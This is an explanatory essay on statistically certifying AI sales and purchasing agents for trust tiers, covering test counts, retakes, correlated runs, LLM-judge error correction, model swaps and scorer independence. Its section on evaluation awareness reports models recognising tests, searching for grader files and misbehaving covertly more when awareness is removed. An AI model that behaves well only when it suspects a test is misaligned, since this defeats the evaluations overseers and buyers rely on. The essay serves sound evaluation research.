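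Real applicants vary more than the two kinds in the example, and a scorer rarely knows how many are good, but it can learn something from the pass rate. Here, 18 per cent of applicants pass the 100-task test, close to the 13 per cent that would pass if all of them were weak. When the two rates are this close, a scorer should suspect that many of the agents in its tier passed by luck.

### Retakes

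A weaker agent that fails the 100-task test can try again. With ten attempts, its chance of passing at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁰, or 76 per cent, and a better agent is almost certain to pass. If every applicant takes up to ten attempts, about 783 of the 1,000 will enter the tier, and only 100 of those, or 13 per cent, will be better agents. If the scorer admitted everyone, the share would be 10 per cent.

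The simplest remedy is to count all the attempts together. After ten attempts, a weaker agent will have failed about 20 tasks in 1,000, which is easy to recognise. A scorer that judges each attempt separately can instead require 528 clean trials per attempt, up from 299. This keeps the overall chance of promoting an agent with a true success rate of exactly 99 per cent below 5 per cent across ten attempts.

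An operator may have a good reason for a retake if it has fixed the agent, since the earlier failures belong to a different version. But a trivial change would also create a new version, and an operator could submit ten near-identical versions at once. The total should therefore include earlier versions unless the operator can show that the change addressed the failures.

The calculation also assumes that nobody has used the test to adjust the agent. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* considers developers who tune a system to pass a zero-failure test. If the agent retakes the test, the scorer needs new tasks as well as a new count.

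### When 300 runs are worth 55

A scorer that can't write 300 different tasks might write 30 and run each one ten times. Runs of the same task tend to have the same result, so each repeat adds less information than a new task would. Statisticians measure this similarity with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if runs of the same task are no more alike than runs of different tasks, and 1 if every run of a task ends the same way.

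If each task is run m times and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task, the equivalent number of independent runs is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 10 runs of each task and ρ at 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so 300 runs are equivalent to about 55 independent ones. A scorer who treated 300 clean runs as independent would claim a success rate above 99 per cent, but 55 clean runs are too few to show even 95 per cent.

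Kaur warns that this conversion is an approximation and shouldn't go straight into an exact formula for confidence limits. She recommends reporting the actual counts alongside a model that allows for the correlation.

More repeats don't help much. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, divide the uncertainty in an average score into two parts:

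variance of the average = (B + W/m) / M

Here M is the number of tasks, B is how much the agent's chance of success varies from task to task, and W is the average run-to-run variance within a task. Increasing m shrinks only the second part. In the example, even a million runs of each of the 30 tasks would give no more evidence than 60 independent runs, such as one run of each of 60 tasks.

Repeats give a precise estimate of how the agent performs on those 30 tasks. A buyer who will always place the same few orders might need nothing else. For other buyers, the scorer also has to estimate performance on tasks it didn't run, and Milletarì and Kundu point out that no number of repeats can correct an unrepresentative selection of tasks.

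In practice, the correlation can be high. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 professional tasks and measured a correlation of 0.78. By the same formula, those 435 runs were worth about 106 independent ones.

Published results don't always show which unit the developer counted. Kaur gives the example of Claude 2, which Anthropic tested on 328 harmful prompts with five responses to each. Anthropic reported that four prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Readers can calculate the rate per prompt from this, but not the rate per response, which is what users experience, because Anthropic didn't say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

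A long conversation raises the same issue. If an expert sends the supplier's agent 100 messages, choosing each one in light of the last reply, Kaur would count one trial, not 100. A scorer who wants a second trial has to start a new conversation with no shared history.

### How consistent are agents from run to run?

An agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next under the same conditions. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this variation across 60,000 runs. It tested three open-weight models with two sets of agent software and two randomness settings, running each of the 12 combinations ten times on each of 500 programming tasks.

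A combination's score varied by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points across the ten runs. Turning off the models' deliberate randomness didn't remove the variation, because rounding differences remained. In one case, two runs matched for 93 tokens and then diverged. One agent searched a single file and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and succeeded.

Differences between runs can decide which tier an agent enters. If the threshold is 33 per cent and the agent's scores range from 31 to 37 per cent, the result depends on which run the scorer sees. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a real difference of two points between agents takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark for each agent, and detecting one point takes 36.

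They also calculated pass@k, the share of tasks that each agent solves at least once in k attempts, and pass^k, the share it solves in all k attempts.

| Agent | Average score on one attempt | Solved at least once in five | Solved all five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 with nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

An operator that counted the best of five attempts could advertise a score of 52.9 per cent for DeepSWE-preview, but a user who needed the same job done five times would see all five attempts succeed on only 15.5 per cent of tasks. Someone buying servers can't usually discard four bad orders and keep the fifth, so pass^k is closer to what the buyer needs to know.

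The single-attempt average can't predict either of the other two figures. If DeepSWE-preview had a 34.4 per cent chance on every task, it would solve only 0.5 per cent of them five times out of five. It solves 15.5 per cent because it is reliable on some tasks and rarely or never solves others. A scorer could therefore grant it a high tier limited to the kinds of work it does reliably.

An agent's overall score can also stay steady across runs while its results on individual tests vary. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of an agent based on the model GLM-5.1. The agent's overall score averaged 67.3 out of 100 with a standard deviation of just 0.94, but of the 32 test situations, it passed 15 every time, failed 1 every time and had mixed results on the other 16.

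Newer models have the same problem. When Sediqin and colleagues ran five models five times on 50 professional tasks, the share of tasks that moved between pass, partial credit and fail ranged from 18 per cent (GPT-5.6 Sol) to 46 per cent (Claude Sonnet 4.6). In the larger set of 87 tasks, Sonnet passed 24 at least once, but only 12 of those every time. On tasks where the original run passed but the result was unstable, the repeats scored lower on average. Selecting good results leads to this kind of drop, because some of them were good by luck.

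Even these measurements of consistency are uncertain. Sonnet's results varied on 25 per cent of tasks in the larger set and 46 per cent in the smaller one, although the smaller set was a random sample of the larger and the settings were the same. With five runs per task, a scorer can identify a very erratic agent but can't rank two similar ones.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, also with five runs per task. Reliability improved only slightly over that period, while accuracy rose much more. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model can attempt a task in more ways. Many models were also sensitive to rewording, so an agent might handle "cancel my subscription" correctly but mishandle "end my plan". The study used only two benchmarks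 and one version of the agent software for each, so other agents may behave differently.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) examines three possible causes of inconsistent behaviour: randomness in the model and its environment, ambiguous instructions, and changes of plan between runs. To compare two versions of an agent, it counts how many tasks change from unreliable to reliable and how many change the other way, because the average can improve even when the agent gets worse at some tasks.

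### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

So far, we have assumed that the scorer knows for certain whether each trial succeeded. If an LLM judge grades the runs, its mistakes can affect the score more than the agent's do.

Suppose the supplier's agent breaks a rule in 0.5 per cent of negotiations, and the judge catches 90 per cent of violations but wrongly flags 2 per cent of clean runs. On average, 1,000 negotiations include 5 violations, and the judge catches 4.5 of them. It also flags about 20 of the 995 clean runs. The agent's violation rate therefore appears to be 2.4 per cent, nearly five times the true rate, and about four in five flags are false.

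Let m be the share of runs the judge flags, c the share of violations it catches and f the share of clean runs it flags by mistake. The true violation rate v satisfies m = cv + f(1 − v), which gives

v = (m − f) / (c − f).

In the example, v is (0.0244 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or 0.5 per cent. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct for errors in medical tests. The paper shows that uncorrected scores make poor systems look better and good systems look worse. If a judge accepts 30 per cent of wrong answers and rejects 10 per cent of right ones, scores are too high when true accuracy is below 75 per cent and too low when it is above. Agents that deserve a high tier are therefore likely to score too low.

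The formula needs values for c and f, which the scorer has to estimate by having people label some runs. Suppose they label a clean runs and b violations, and the judge grades n runs of the agent. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[m(1 − m)/n + (1 − v)² f(1 − f)/a + v² c(1 − c)/b] / (c − f)².

With 1,000 graded runs, 200 labelled clean runs and 50 labelled violations, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 0 to 2.9 per cent. If the judge graded a million runs, the upper limit would fall only to 2.7 per cent, because most of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate. Getting the upper limit below 1 per cent would take about 10,000 graded runs and 10,000 labelled clean runs.

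When violations are rare, having a person check every flag takes much less work. In 1,000 runs, that person would read about 24 transcripts. If 5 of them contain real violations, the scorer only has to allow for the 10 per cent of violations that the judge misses, which gives an interval of about 0.2 to 1.3 per cent for the violation rate.

Reviewing flags also makes the zero-failure rule usable. With this judge, an agent that never broke a rule would have only a 0.2 per cent chance of completing 299 runs without a false flag. If people clear the false flags, the scorer can apply the rule, but needs 332 clean runs instead of 299 to make up for missed violations. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) offers a statistical alternative, a test that limits false certification even when the judge's error rates are uncertain. The test needs fewer runs when the judge is more accurate.

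Correction is less reliable when the judge is poor. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) explains that as c − f approaches zero, dividing by it magnifies any error in the estimates. Correction can also mislead if the scorer measures the judge's error rates on one agent and reuses them for every other agent. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 3 per cent of clean runs from a second supplier's agent, perhaps because that agent writes in an unusual style. If the scorer still assumes 2 per cent, a true violation rate of 0.5 per cent will appear as 1.6 per cent.

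Fiedler found a real case in which reusing error rates reversed a comparison. On a set of biology questions, a judge's accuracy differed so much between two models that the corrected scores put the wrong one ahead with high confidence. He recommends labelling some runs from each model before sharing error rates between them, although this reduces the amount of labelling that sharing avoids.

### Averages or minimums?

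A trust score often combines several dimensions. Suppose the supplier's agent scores 0.98 each for accurate quotes, on-time delivery, correct invoices and staying within its authority, but 0.50 for keeping budgets confidential. Its average is 0.88, so it can enter a tier that requires an average of 0.85, even though it leaks half of its customers' budgets. If the tier instead requires at least 0.90 on every dimension, the agent can't enter until the supplier fixes the leak.

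Rabanser and colleagues use both methods. Their overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness (how well the agent copes with faults and rewording) and predictability (whether it can predict when it is likely to fail). They treat safety as a separate hard limit because including it in the average could hide a rare catastrophe. They suggest that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial into real use.

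Averaging several checks can give a very different result from requiring a pass on every one. Sediqin and colleagues applied four checks to 84 benchmark runs recorded as passes. They asked whether the benchmark's own grading program confirmed the result, whether the agent had worked out its answer, whether it had reported its work honestly, and whether five repeats gave a stable result. The average pass rate across the four checks was 73 per cent, but only 19 runs (22.6 per cent) passed all four. On a second benchmark, 76 of 180 such runs (42.2 per cent) passed all four.

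Some of those rejections reflect missing evidence. If the researchers couldn't run the grading program again, the run failed the first check, whatever the agent had done. Leaving out those runs raises the share only to 25.7 per cent. But a tier with many minimums could refuse good agents because nobody had measured them on every dimension.

Setting a minimum for each dimension also requires more trials. Showing a success rate above 99 per cent on five dimensions takes 299 trials without a failure for each, unless one negotiation can test several. A good agent is also more likely to fail by chance. If it has a 95 per cent chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has a 77 per cent chance of passing them all. But adding tests doesn't make false promotion more likely, because an agent that leaks budgets still has to pass the confidentiality test, however well it does on the others.

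Averaging is reasonable when strength on one dimension makes up for weakness on another. A buyer might accept slightly slower delivery in return for more accurate quotes, but prompt invoices don't make up for a leaked budget.

### Setting the threshold from the costs of error

The 95 per cent confidence level is a convention. A relying party can choose a better level by comparing what it would lose by promoting a bad agent with what it would lose by refusing a good one.

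Let F be the cost of promoting a weaker agent and R the cost of refusing a better one. Promotion makes sense when the chance that the agent is weaker, multiplied by F, is less than the chance that it is better, multiplied by R. Suppose promoting a weaker agent would cost the purchasing company $3,000 on average in late or missing servers, and refusing a better one would mean paying another supplier $500 more. F is then six times R, so the company should promote the agent only if the odds that it is better are at least six to one.

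With the two kinds of agent from the earlier example, each success multiplies the odds that the agent is the better kind by 0.995/0.98, or about 1.015. If one applicant in ten is the better kind, the odds start at one to nine, and it takes 263 successes in a row to reach six to one.

| Better agents among applicants | Successes in a row needed if F is 6 times R | Successes in a row needed if F is 60 times R |
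|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 118 | 270 |
| 1 in 10 | 263 | 415 |

A single failure needn't disqualify the agent. A weaker agent is four times as likely to fail a given task, so one failure cuts the odds that this is a stronger agent to a quarter of what they were, and the agent needs about 91 more successes to make up for it.

Raising the stakes tenfold adds only 152 successes, but measuring rarer failures takes far more trials. Kaur applies the same reasoning to a regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts with even odds. If an unsafe model causes harm in 1 per cent of trials and an acceptable one in 0.5 per cent, the regulator needs 915 clean trials. If both rates are a tenth as high, it needs 9,204, and if they are a hundredth as high, 92,097.

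The consequences also depend on what the tier allows. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks can be a useful assistant if a person reviews its work, but may be unacceptable if it acts alone. A scorer could therefore require 59 trials without a failure for a tier in which people approve every order, and require the longest tests only for the tier in which agents act without approval.

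A shared tier has to serve buyers who face different consequences if an agent fails. A company ordering a $40 keyboard might accept an agent after 59 clean trials, while a hospital ordering equipment might want 3,000. If the scorer publishes only the tier, neither can tell whether the agent meets its own standard. Each could check using the number of independent trials, the number of failures, the number of repeats per task and the grader's error rates. Such figures are scarce. Kaur reviewed nine public safety documents from leading AI developers and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful responses and trials.

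## Does a high score predict how the agent will behave later?

If the hardware supplier's agent has completed 299 independent negotiations without leaking a budget, and people have checked the grading, the scorer can be 95 per cent confident that the agent would leak in fewer than 1 per cent of further tests of the same kind. The purchasing company can apply that result to a real order next spring only if the agent treats real buyers as it treated the scorer, real orders resemble the test orders, and the supplier is still running the same agent.

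### Can an agent tell a test from a real order?

An agent may behave better than usual if it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that it rose from 1 or 2 per cent in Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 20.6 per cent in experimental models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Some models searched for files with names such as "grader.py" and reasoned about what the grader wanted. Covert misbehaviour increased when researchers removed the awareness and decreased when they added it.

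These percentages depend heavily on the test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research also found Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about evaluations in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. The paper adds that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

To measure how well models recognise tests, Li and colleagues collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. The chance that a model rated a test transcript as more test-like than a real one ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model from each of the three closed-model developers did better than its predecessors. The sample goes no further than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so it doesn't cover the strongest current models.

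Part of this may reflect writing style. In a separate experiment with six models, differences in which model wrote the real-use transcripts accounted for 11 per cent of the variation in ratings. Li and colleagues also asked each model directly, so they measured what models can recognise, not how often they think about it unprompted or act on it.

Checking an agent's reasoning for remarks about being tested doesn't solve the problem. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared the internal values of six open-weight models when the prompt said they were talking to a real user and when it said they were talking to an evaluator. They then used the difference to separate real chats from questions in an honesty test. At each model's best layer, the ranking accuracy was above 0.7.

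The models hardly ever mentioned this distinction. Across 3,000 answers per model, each model explicitly recognised the test or adapted to it in at most 0.2 per cent of answers and showed no sign of awareness in at least 93.9 per cent. The internal signal also didn't reliably predict which answers would mention a test. The signal may partly reflect the difference between casual chats and exam questions, but a scorer still can't treat an agent's silence about a test as evidence that it was unaware of it.

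### What recognition does to a pass mark

Suppose the supplier's agent never leaks a budget when it suspects a test, but leaks at a rate of b when it thinks the buyer is real. Let r be the share of tests that it takes for tests, and s the share of real negotiations that it mistakes for tests. Then

leak rate in tests = (1 − r)b

leak rate in real use = (1 − s)b

and the real rate is (1 − s)/(1 − r) times the measured one. The table shows how many clean tests the scorer needs to establish, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than 1 per cent of real negotiations end in a leak.

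| Tests the agent recognises | Real negotiations it mistakes for tests | Real leak rate compared with the test rate | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | Same | 299 |
| 50% | 20% | 1.6 times | 478 |
| 80% | 20% | 4 times | 1,197 |
| 95% | 20% | 16 times | 4,792 |
| 100% | 20% | No limit | No number is enough |

An agent that suspects it is being tested will behave equally well towards real buyers if it is equally suspicious of them. Its score is misleading only when it can tell tests from real orders. A scorer can therefore make its tests look more like real orders, or give the agent reason to suspect that any real order might be a test.

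In practice, the scorer doesn't know r or s. It could estimate them by asking the agent's model to distinguish past tests from real negotiations, as Li and colleagues did, but the model might not answer honestly. Awareness of being tested can also make a score too low. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it realises its actions have no consequences there.

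The supplier's ordinary software could also detect a test. If the scorer always connects from the same address, the supplier could send the scorer's requests to a more careful model. Proof of which model ran would reveal this only if someone compared the proofs the scorer receives with those buyers receive.

### How evaluators respond

One response is to build tests from real conversations. OpenAI's researchers have a method that removes the last reply from a real conversation and has the model under test write a new one. When Li and colleagues examined this method, the original model's style still affected the ratings even after they replaced the last nine messages. A scorer of sales agents could use the method on past negotiations if buyers agreed to share them, though the agent might detect that somebody else had written its earlier messages.

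Another response is to examine the model's internal values. Apollo Research, in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), argues that evaluation awareness increasingly affects tests that look only at a model's outputs, and asks for deeper access. A scorer with that access could suppress the model's internal signal that it is being tested and see whether the agent behaves worse. This requires care, because one of the models Heidari and colleagues altered began to return empty answers when they pushed its internal values too far. An outside scorer usually can't make such changes to a closed model.

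An evaluator should sometimes withhold its verdict. The forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research found so much evaluation awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. A tier scheme needs an option for inconclusive results, because a scorer who can only pass or fail an agent would have to assign a label the evidence doesn't support.

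Li and colleagues recommend publishing test results with a measure of how easily models recognise the test. A buyer would then know that 299 clean runs on a test that models usually recognise may be weaker evidence than 100 on one they usually mistake for real use. In *Evaluation Awareness*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) also wants policymakers to keep models' reasoning readable, give outside evaluators meaningful access and strengthen safeguards after release. Those safeguards matter most where tests are least reliable, because a safeguard such as a spending limit still works even if the agent recognised every test.

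### What kind of work did the agent do well?

Even an agent that can't recognise a test may have earned its score on easier work than the buyer needs done. Suppose the supplier's agent has sold both keyboards and servers.

| | Keyboard orders | Server orders | All orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of orders | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Value of each order | $40 | $20,000 | |
| Failed orders | 5 | 10 | 15 |
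| Success rate | 99.5% | 50% | 98.5% |
| Share of money in failed orders | 0.5% | 50% | 45.6% |

The agent's overall success rate is 98.5 per cent, but almost half the money went into failed orders. A buyer can correct for this by weighting the success rate for each type of order by that type's share of the buyer's own orders. If one in five of its orders is for servers, it should expect a success rate of 0.8 × 99.5 + 0.2 × 50, or about 90 per cent. A buyer who only wants servers should expect 50 per cent, but that estimate is based on just 20 server orders, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 27 to 73 per cent.

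A supplier planning a fraud could build this kind of record on purpose without losing money. If it earns $3 on each keyboard, it makes $600 from 200 honest sales and gets a spotless record, which it can then use to win a $20,000 order that it never intends to fill. The record only shows how the supplier behaves when cheating would bring in $40. A tier could therefore limit orders to sizes that the agent has already handled often enough.

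Tasks differ in other relevant ways besides size. Tomašev and colleagues also classify them by how serious a failure would be, whether anyone can undo the action and how easily someone can check the result. They want stricter controls on irreversible actions, such as making a financial trade or sending an email to an outsider, than on reversible ones, such as drafting the email. Routine work with a clear right answer is the easiest to grade, so it will tend to dominate any large collection of results, but a buyer may most need evidence about work that is hard to check.

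A record may also fail to carry over to a different kind of work. In *AgentReputation*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) imagine a client choosing between two agents to audit the security of a financial program that holds $10 million.

| | Agent α | Agent β |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging tasks | 500, with 92% success | 50, with 88% success |
| Security audits | 10 | 30, with 85% success |
| Who checked the audits | Automated scanners | Expert reviewers |

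A single reputation score would probably favour α, which has done far more work with a higher success rate. Chishti and colleagues would instead keep a separate record, or "reputation card", for each type of task. Within a card, recent results and results from stricter checks would count for more. The client would ignore the debugging tasks and choose β, which has three times as many checked audits as α and had them checked by experts rather than scanners.

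Choosing β seems right, but Chishti and colleagues haven't tested how well skill at debugging predicts skill at security audits. They propose to ignore debugging results, although both tasks require an agent to read code and find mistakes. A client could give the results a small weight until someone measures how well they predict audit skill. The scheme also ranks expert review above automated tests without specifying how much more a review should count, which they list as an open problem.

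Separate records also leave less evidence in each one. If a scorer divides 300 clean jobs evenly among six types, the upper limit on the failure rate for each type is about 6 per cent instead of 1 per cent. With only 30 audits, agent β's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 65 to 96 per cent. Finer categories make the evidence more relevant but less precise, so the scorer should separate tasks only where it expects the agent's performance to differ.

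### Is it still the same agent?

A supplier can replace an agent's model, rewrite its instructions or give it new tools without changing the agent's name. In the ERC-8004 discussion on Ethereum's forum, an AI developer objected that neither A2A nor ERC-8004 includes the language model in the agent's signature, even though agents can behave very differently with different models.

Someone replied in the thread that if a service depends on a particular model, validators can design a re-execution or attestation that checks for it, and "otherwise it is fine to simply rely on reputation." But the validation part of the standard is barely used, and reputation has the weakness the developer described, because customers' ratings of the old model stay with the agent when the supplier installs a new one.

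Suppose a tier requires an agent to fill an average of 95 per cent of orders correctly. An agent in that tier has filled 99 per cent of 1,000 orders correctly when its supplier switches it to a cheaper model that fills only 90 per cent correctly. How long the agent keeps its tier depends on how far back the average goes.

| Orders in the average | New orders before the average falls to 95% | Failures among those orders | Highest success rate that a clean record can show |
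|---|---|---|---|
| All since registration | 800 | 80 | 99.7% |
| Last 500 | 222 | 22 | 99.4% |
| Last 100 | 44 | 4 | 97.0% |

A short record reveals the change sooner, but it has too few orders to support a high tier. (The last column assumes a record of 1,000, 500 or 100 orders without a failure.) If the scorer knows when the model changed, it can start a new count on that date and doesn't have to choose between a long record and a short one. But the version number on an agent card isn't enough to establish that date, because the operator writes it.

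Hood's AGTP-TRUST can make the problem worse because it lets agents with a clean history score higher the longer they have been in service. The agent in the example would keep that credit after the switch, even though the new model had no service history.

The Cloud Security Alliance's overview of the Agentic Trust Framework requires "continuous validation" for a Principal but doesn't list a change of model as a reason to evaluate an agent again. The framework's identity requirements include a permanent identifier, a documented owner and purpose, and a list of claimed capabilities, but not the model's version. Monitoring for unusual behaviour might reveal a bad replacement model, but only after it had started work. A company that wants more protection could treat an agent with a new model as a Junior until it passes the Senior gates again.

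Repeating every test after every change would be expensive, and operators might put off useful repairs to avoid it. The scorer can instead match the test to the change. After a small edit to the instructions, 59 clean trials would show that the success rate hadn't fallen below 95 per cent. A new model or a new payment tool would justify the full 299 trials. Small edits can add up to a large change, so the scorer should also require the full test after a certain number of them.

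### Selling a record or starting again

The agent may also be sold, and its ERC-8004 feedback goes with it. The highest bidder for a trusted identity may be someone who plans to misuse it. If a good record would bring an honest newcomer $3,000 in extra profit, the newcomer would pay no more than that for it, but someone planning a single $20,000 fraud could pay several times as much and still make a profit.

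Some sales are legitimate. If another company takes over the supplier and keeps its staff, warehouse and agent, the old record is still useful. A scorer could suspend a high tier after any transfer and restore it once the new owner has passed a shorter test. But this works only if the scorer notices the transfer. The supplier could sell the company that holds the token or hand over the private key, and either way the blockchain would still show the same owner.

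An operator with a bad record can start again under a new identity. New agents under AGTP-TRUST should start at 0.40 or more, so the operator of an agent at 0.30 could gain at least 0.10 by abandoning it and registering a new one. Agents are therefore likely to stay below 0.40 only if their operators can't register again or haven't thought of doing so. A new agent can also qualify for Tier 1 immediately if the operator still controls its domain.

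One weakness in Hood's comparison with credit ratings is that an operator can escape a bad record by creating a new agent. Credit bureaus match people to identifiers that national authorities issue, such as social security numbers, and few people can get a new one to escape their debts. AGTP also has an identifier for the owner, so an issuer could carry a bad record over to the owner's next agent, but the owner could avoid this by setting up a new company.

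Starting every new agent at the bottom would remove the incentive to re-register, but it would treat an honest newcomer like a known cheat. Chishti and colleagues suggest that newcomers could put up a larger deposit, begin with work in a restricted environment or complete demonstration tasks. These measures discourage re-registration only if they cost more than keeping the bad record. If a low score costs a supplier $5,000 in lost sales and a new identity costs $1,000 in fees and demonstration tasks, the supplier will register again. Raising the cost of a new identity to $6,000 would stop this, but every honest newcomer would have to pay it too.

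### How old is the evidence?

AGTP-TRUST's recommended limits on the age of a score vary with the operation, and buyers may tighten or relax them.

| Operation | Maximum age of the score |
|---|---|
| Look up information | 24 hours |
| Run a task with no effect outside the agent | 1 hour |
| Change outside data or make a transaction | 5 minutes |
| Delegate work with elevated authority | 1 minute |
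| Make a purchase | 30 seconds |

The score's age is counted from when the issuer computed it, not from when anyone last observed the agent. If the scorer tested the supplier's agent in January and reruns its formula every 30 seconds, the purchasing agent will see a fresh score in December based on evidence that is eleven months old. The limits stop the supplier from reusing an outdated score, but they don't ensure that the evidence is recent, and a buyer could easily mistake a recent timestamp for a recent test.

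The issuer could prevent this mistake by also publishing the dates of its oldest and newest evidence and the version of the agent it observed. Hood doesn't require any of these, but his rules do treat a score without a computation time as if it didn't exist. An issuer could treat a score without an evidence date the same way.

Evidence loses its value faster when the agent changes more often. Suppose suppliers make a major change to their agents every 12 weeks on average, at unpredictable times. The chance that the tested version is still in use is then 72 per cent after 4 weeks, 37 per cent after 12 and 11 per cent after 26. A buyer who can verify the version doesn't have to guess, but the evidence will still go out of date eventually because the agent's surroundings change too. The supplier might connect the agent to a less accurate stock system, or attackers might find a form of prompt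 injection that nobody knew about when the scorer ran its tests.

A scorer can keep its evidence recent by spreading its trials over the year. With a budget of about 300 trials a year, it could run six a week on the supplier's agent instead of running them all every January. If the agent's success rate then dropped to 90 per cent, the scorer would have a 92 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure within four weeks. With annual testing, the decline could go unnoticed for most of a year.

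One failure shouldn't be enough to demote the agent, because an agent that succeeds 99.5 per cent of the time still has an 11 per cent chance of failing at least one probe in any four weeks. After a failure, the scorer could run a larger test and lower the agent's spending limit until the result is in. The agent will also find it harder to recognise the probes as tests if they arrive at irregular times from buyers who look ordinary.

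## Who should do the scoring, and who checks the scorer?

A scorer could test the hardware supplier's agent all year and still choose easy tasks, overlook a leaked budget or withhold a bad result. Buyers rarely see the tests, so they need a way to tell how much influence the supplier has over the scorer.

### Four tests of independence

A scorer is independent to the extent that the party it scores can't influence the result. To judge this, a buyer can ask who pays the scorer, who chooses the tasks, who has access to the agent and its records, and who decides what to publish. The table shows typical answers for four kinds of scorer.

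| Scorer | Who pays? | Who chooses the tasks? | What can the scorer examine? | Who decides on publication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier itself | The supplier | The supplier | Everything | The supplier |
| A security vendor with a public registry | The vendor, out of its product sales | The vendor, if it runs any tests | Mostly public documents | The vendor |
| An auditor that the supplier hires | The supplier | The auditor or the supplier, depending on the contract | Whatever the contract allows | Usually the supplier |
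| A public institute | Taxpayers | The institute | Whatever the supplier agrees to, unless the law requires more | The institute, within any confidentiality agreement |

The supplier has the best access to its agent and the most to gain from a flattering score. A company that grades its own purchasing agent, as in the Agentic Trust Framework, has less reason to cheat because it bears the losses from the agent's mistakes. But the team that built the agent may want it promoted to a higher tier more than the company does.

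A security vendor that scores agents doesn't need the supplier's money, but it may gain customers when agents look risky. Adversa AI and SecureAuth, for example, both publish scores and sell security products. A public institute has nothing to sell, but a government that wants its own industry to succeed could pressure it. If the institute has no legal right to see the supplier's records, the supplier could also respond to a harsh report by refusing access next time.

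### When the scored party pays

A fixed fee prevents the supplier from paying more for a pass. But an auditor may still think that future work depends on favourable findings, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of leading AI developers. If the supplier pays $10,000 a year and can change auditors at any time, an auditor that fails the supplier's agent could lose $50,000 in fees over five years.

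An experiment on pollution audits shows how much this can matter. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who reported their emissions to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy.

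Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59 per cent. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants they audited also cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several rules at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment. The second team could also re-measure a chimney's emissions, but nobody can repeat a negotiation exactly. Still, a marketplace could copy most of the design by charging every supplier the same levy, assigning scorers at random and having someone else re-score a sample of agents.

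Where the audited company does pay the auditor, many professions consider the auditor's independence threatened once one client provides 10 or 15 per cent of its fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that auditors of leading AI developers could stay below those limits, because there are so few developers. An auditor with five equal clients would get 20 per cent of its fees from each. A scorer of ordinary sales agents might have hundreds of clients and could easily stay below either limit.

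### Are trust scores like credit scores?

Hood, who models AGTP-TRUST's scores on consumer credit ratings, argues that bureaus such as Experian and Equifax already know how to collect evidence, handle disputes and distribute scores.

The incentives of whoever scores agents will depend partly on who pays for the scores. Lenders usually pay for the credit scores of people who want loans, and they lose money if a score is too generous. But companies that issue bonds usually pay for the ratings of their own bonds. Hood leaves open who pays for an agent's score. If suppliers pay, the scorer's incentives will be closer to those of a bond rating agency.

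The scorer may also have a stake in the agent's identity. Under Hood's definitions, the issuer of a Tier 1 agent's score is also the authority behind the agent's identity check at registration. The provenance part of the score includes the governance platform's reputation, so a platform that both registers and scores agents would be scoring its own reputation.

An issuer's choice of formula can decide whether a buyer accepts an agent. Suppose an agent scores 1.00 for provenance, 0.95 for attestation, 0.95 for compliance and 0.70 for behaviour. A plain average gives it 0.90, while a formula that puts 70 per cent of the weight on behaviour and 10 per cent on each of the others gives it 0.78. A buyer with a threshold of 0.85 would accept the agent only if the issuer used the plain average.

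If both issuers publish the breakdown, as Hood recommends, the buyer can apply its own weights. But the buyer still won't know whether the two issuers mean the same thing by a behaviour score of 0.70, because the draft defines only three points on the scale: 0 for no trust, 0.5 for neutral and 1 for maximum trust.

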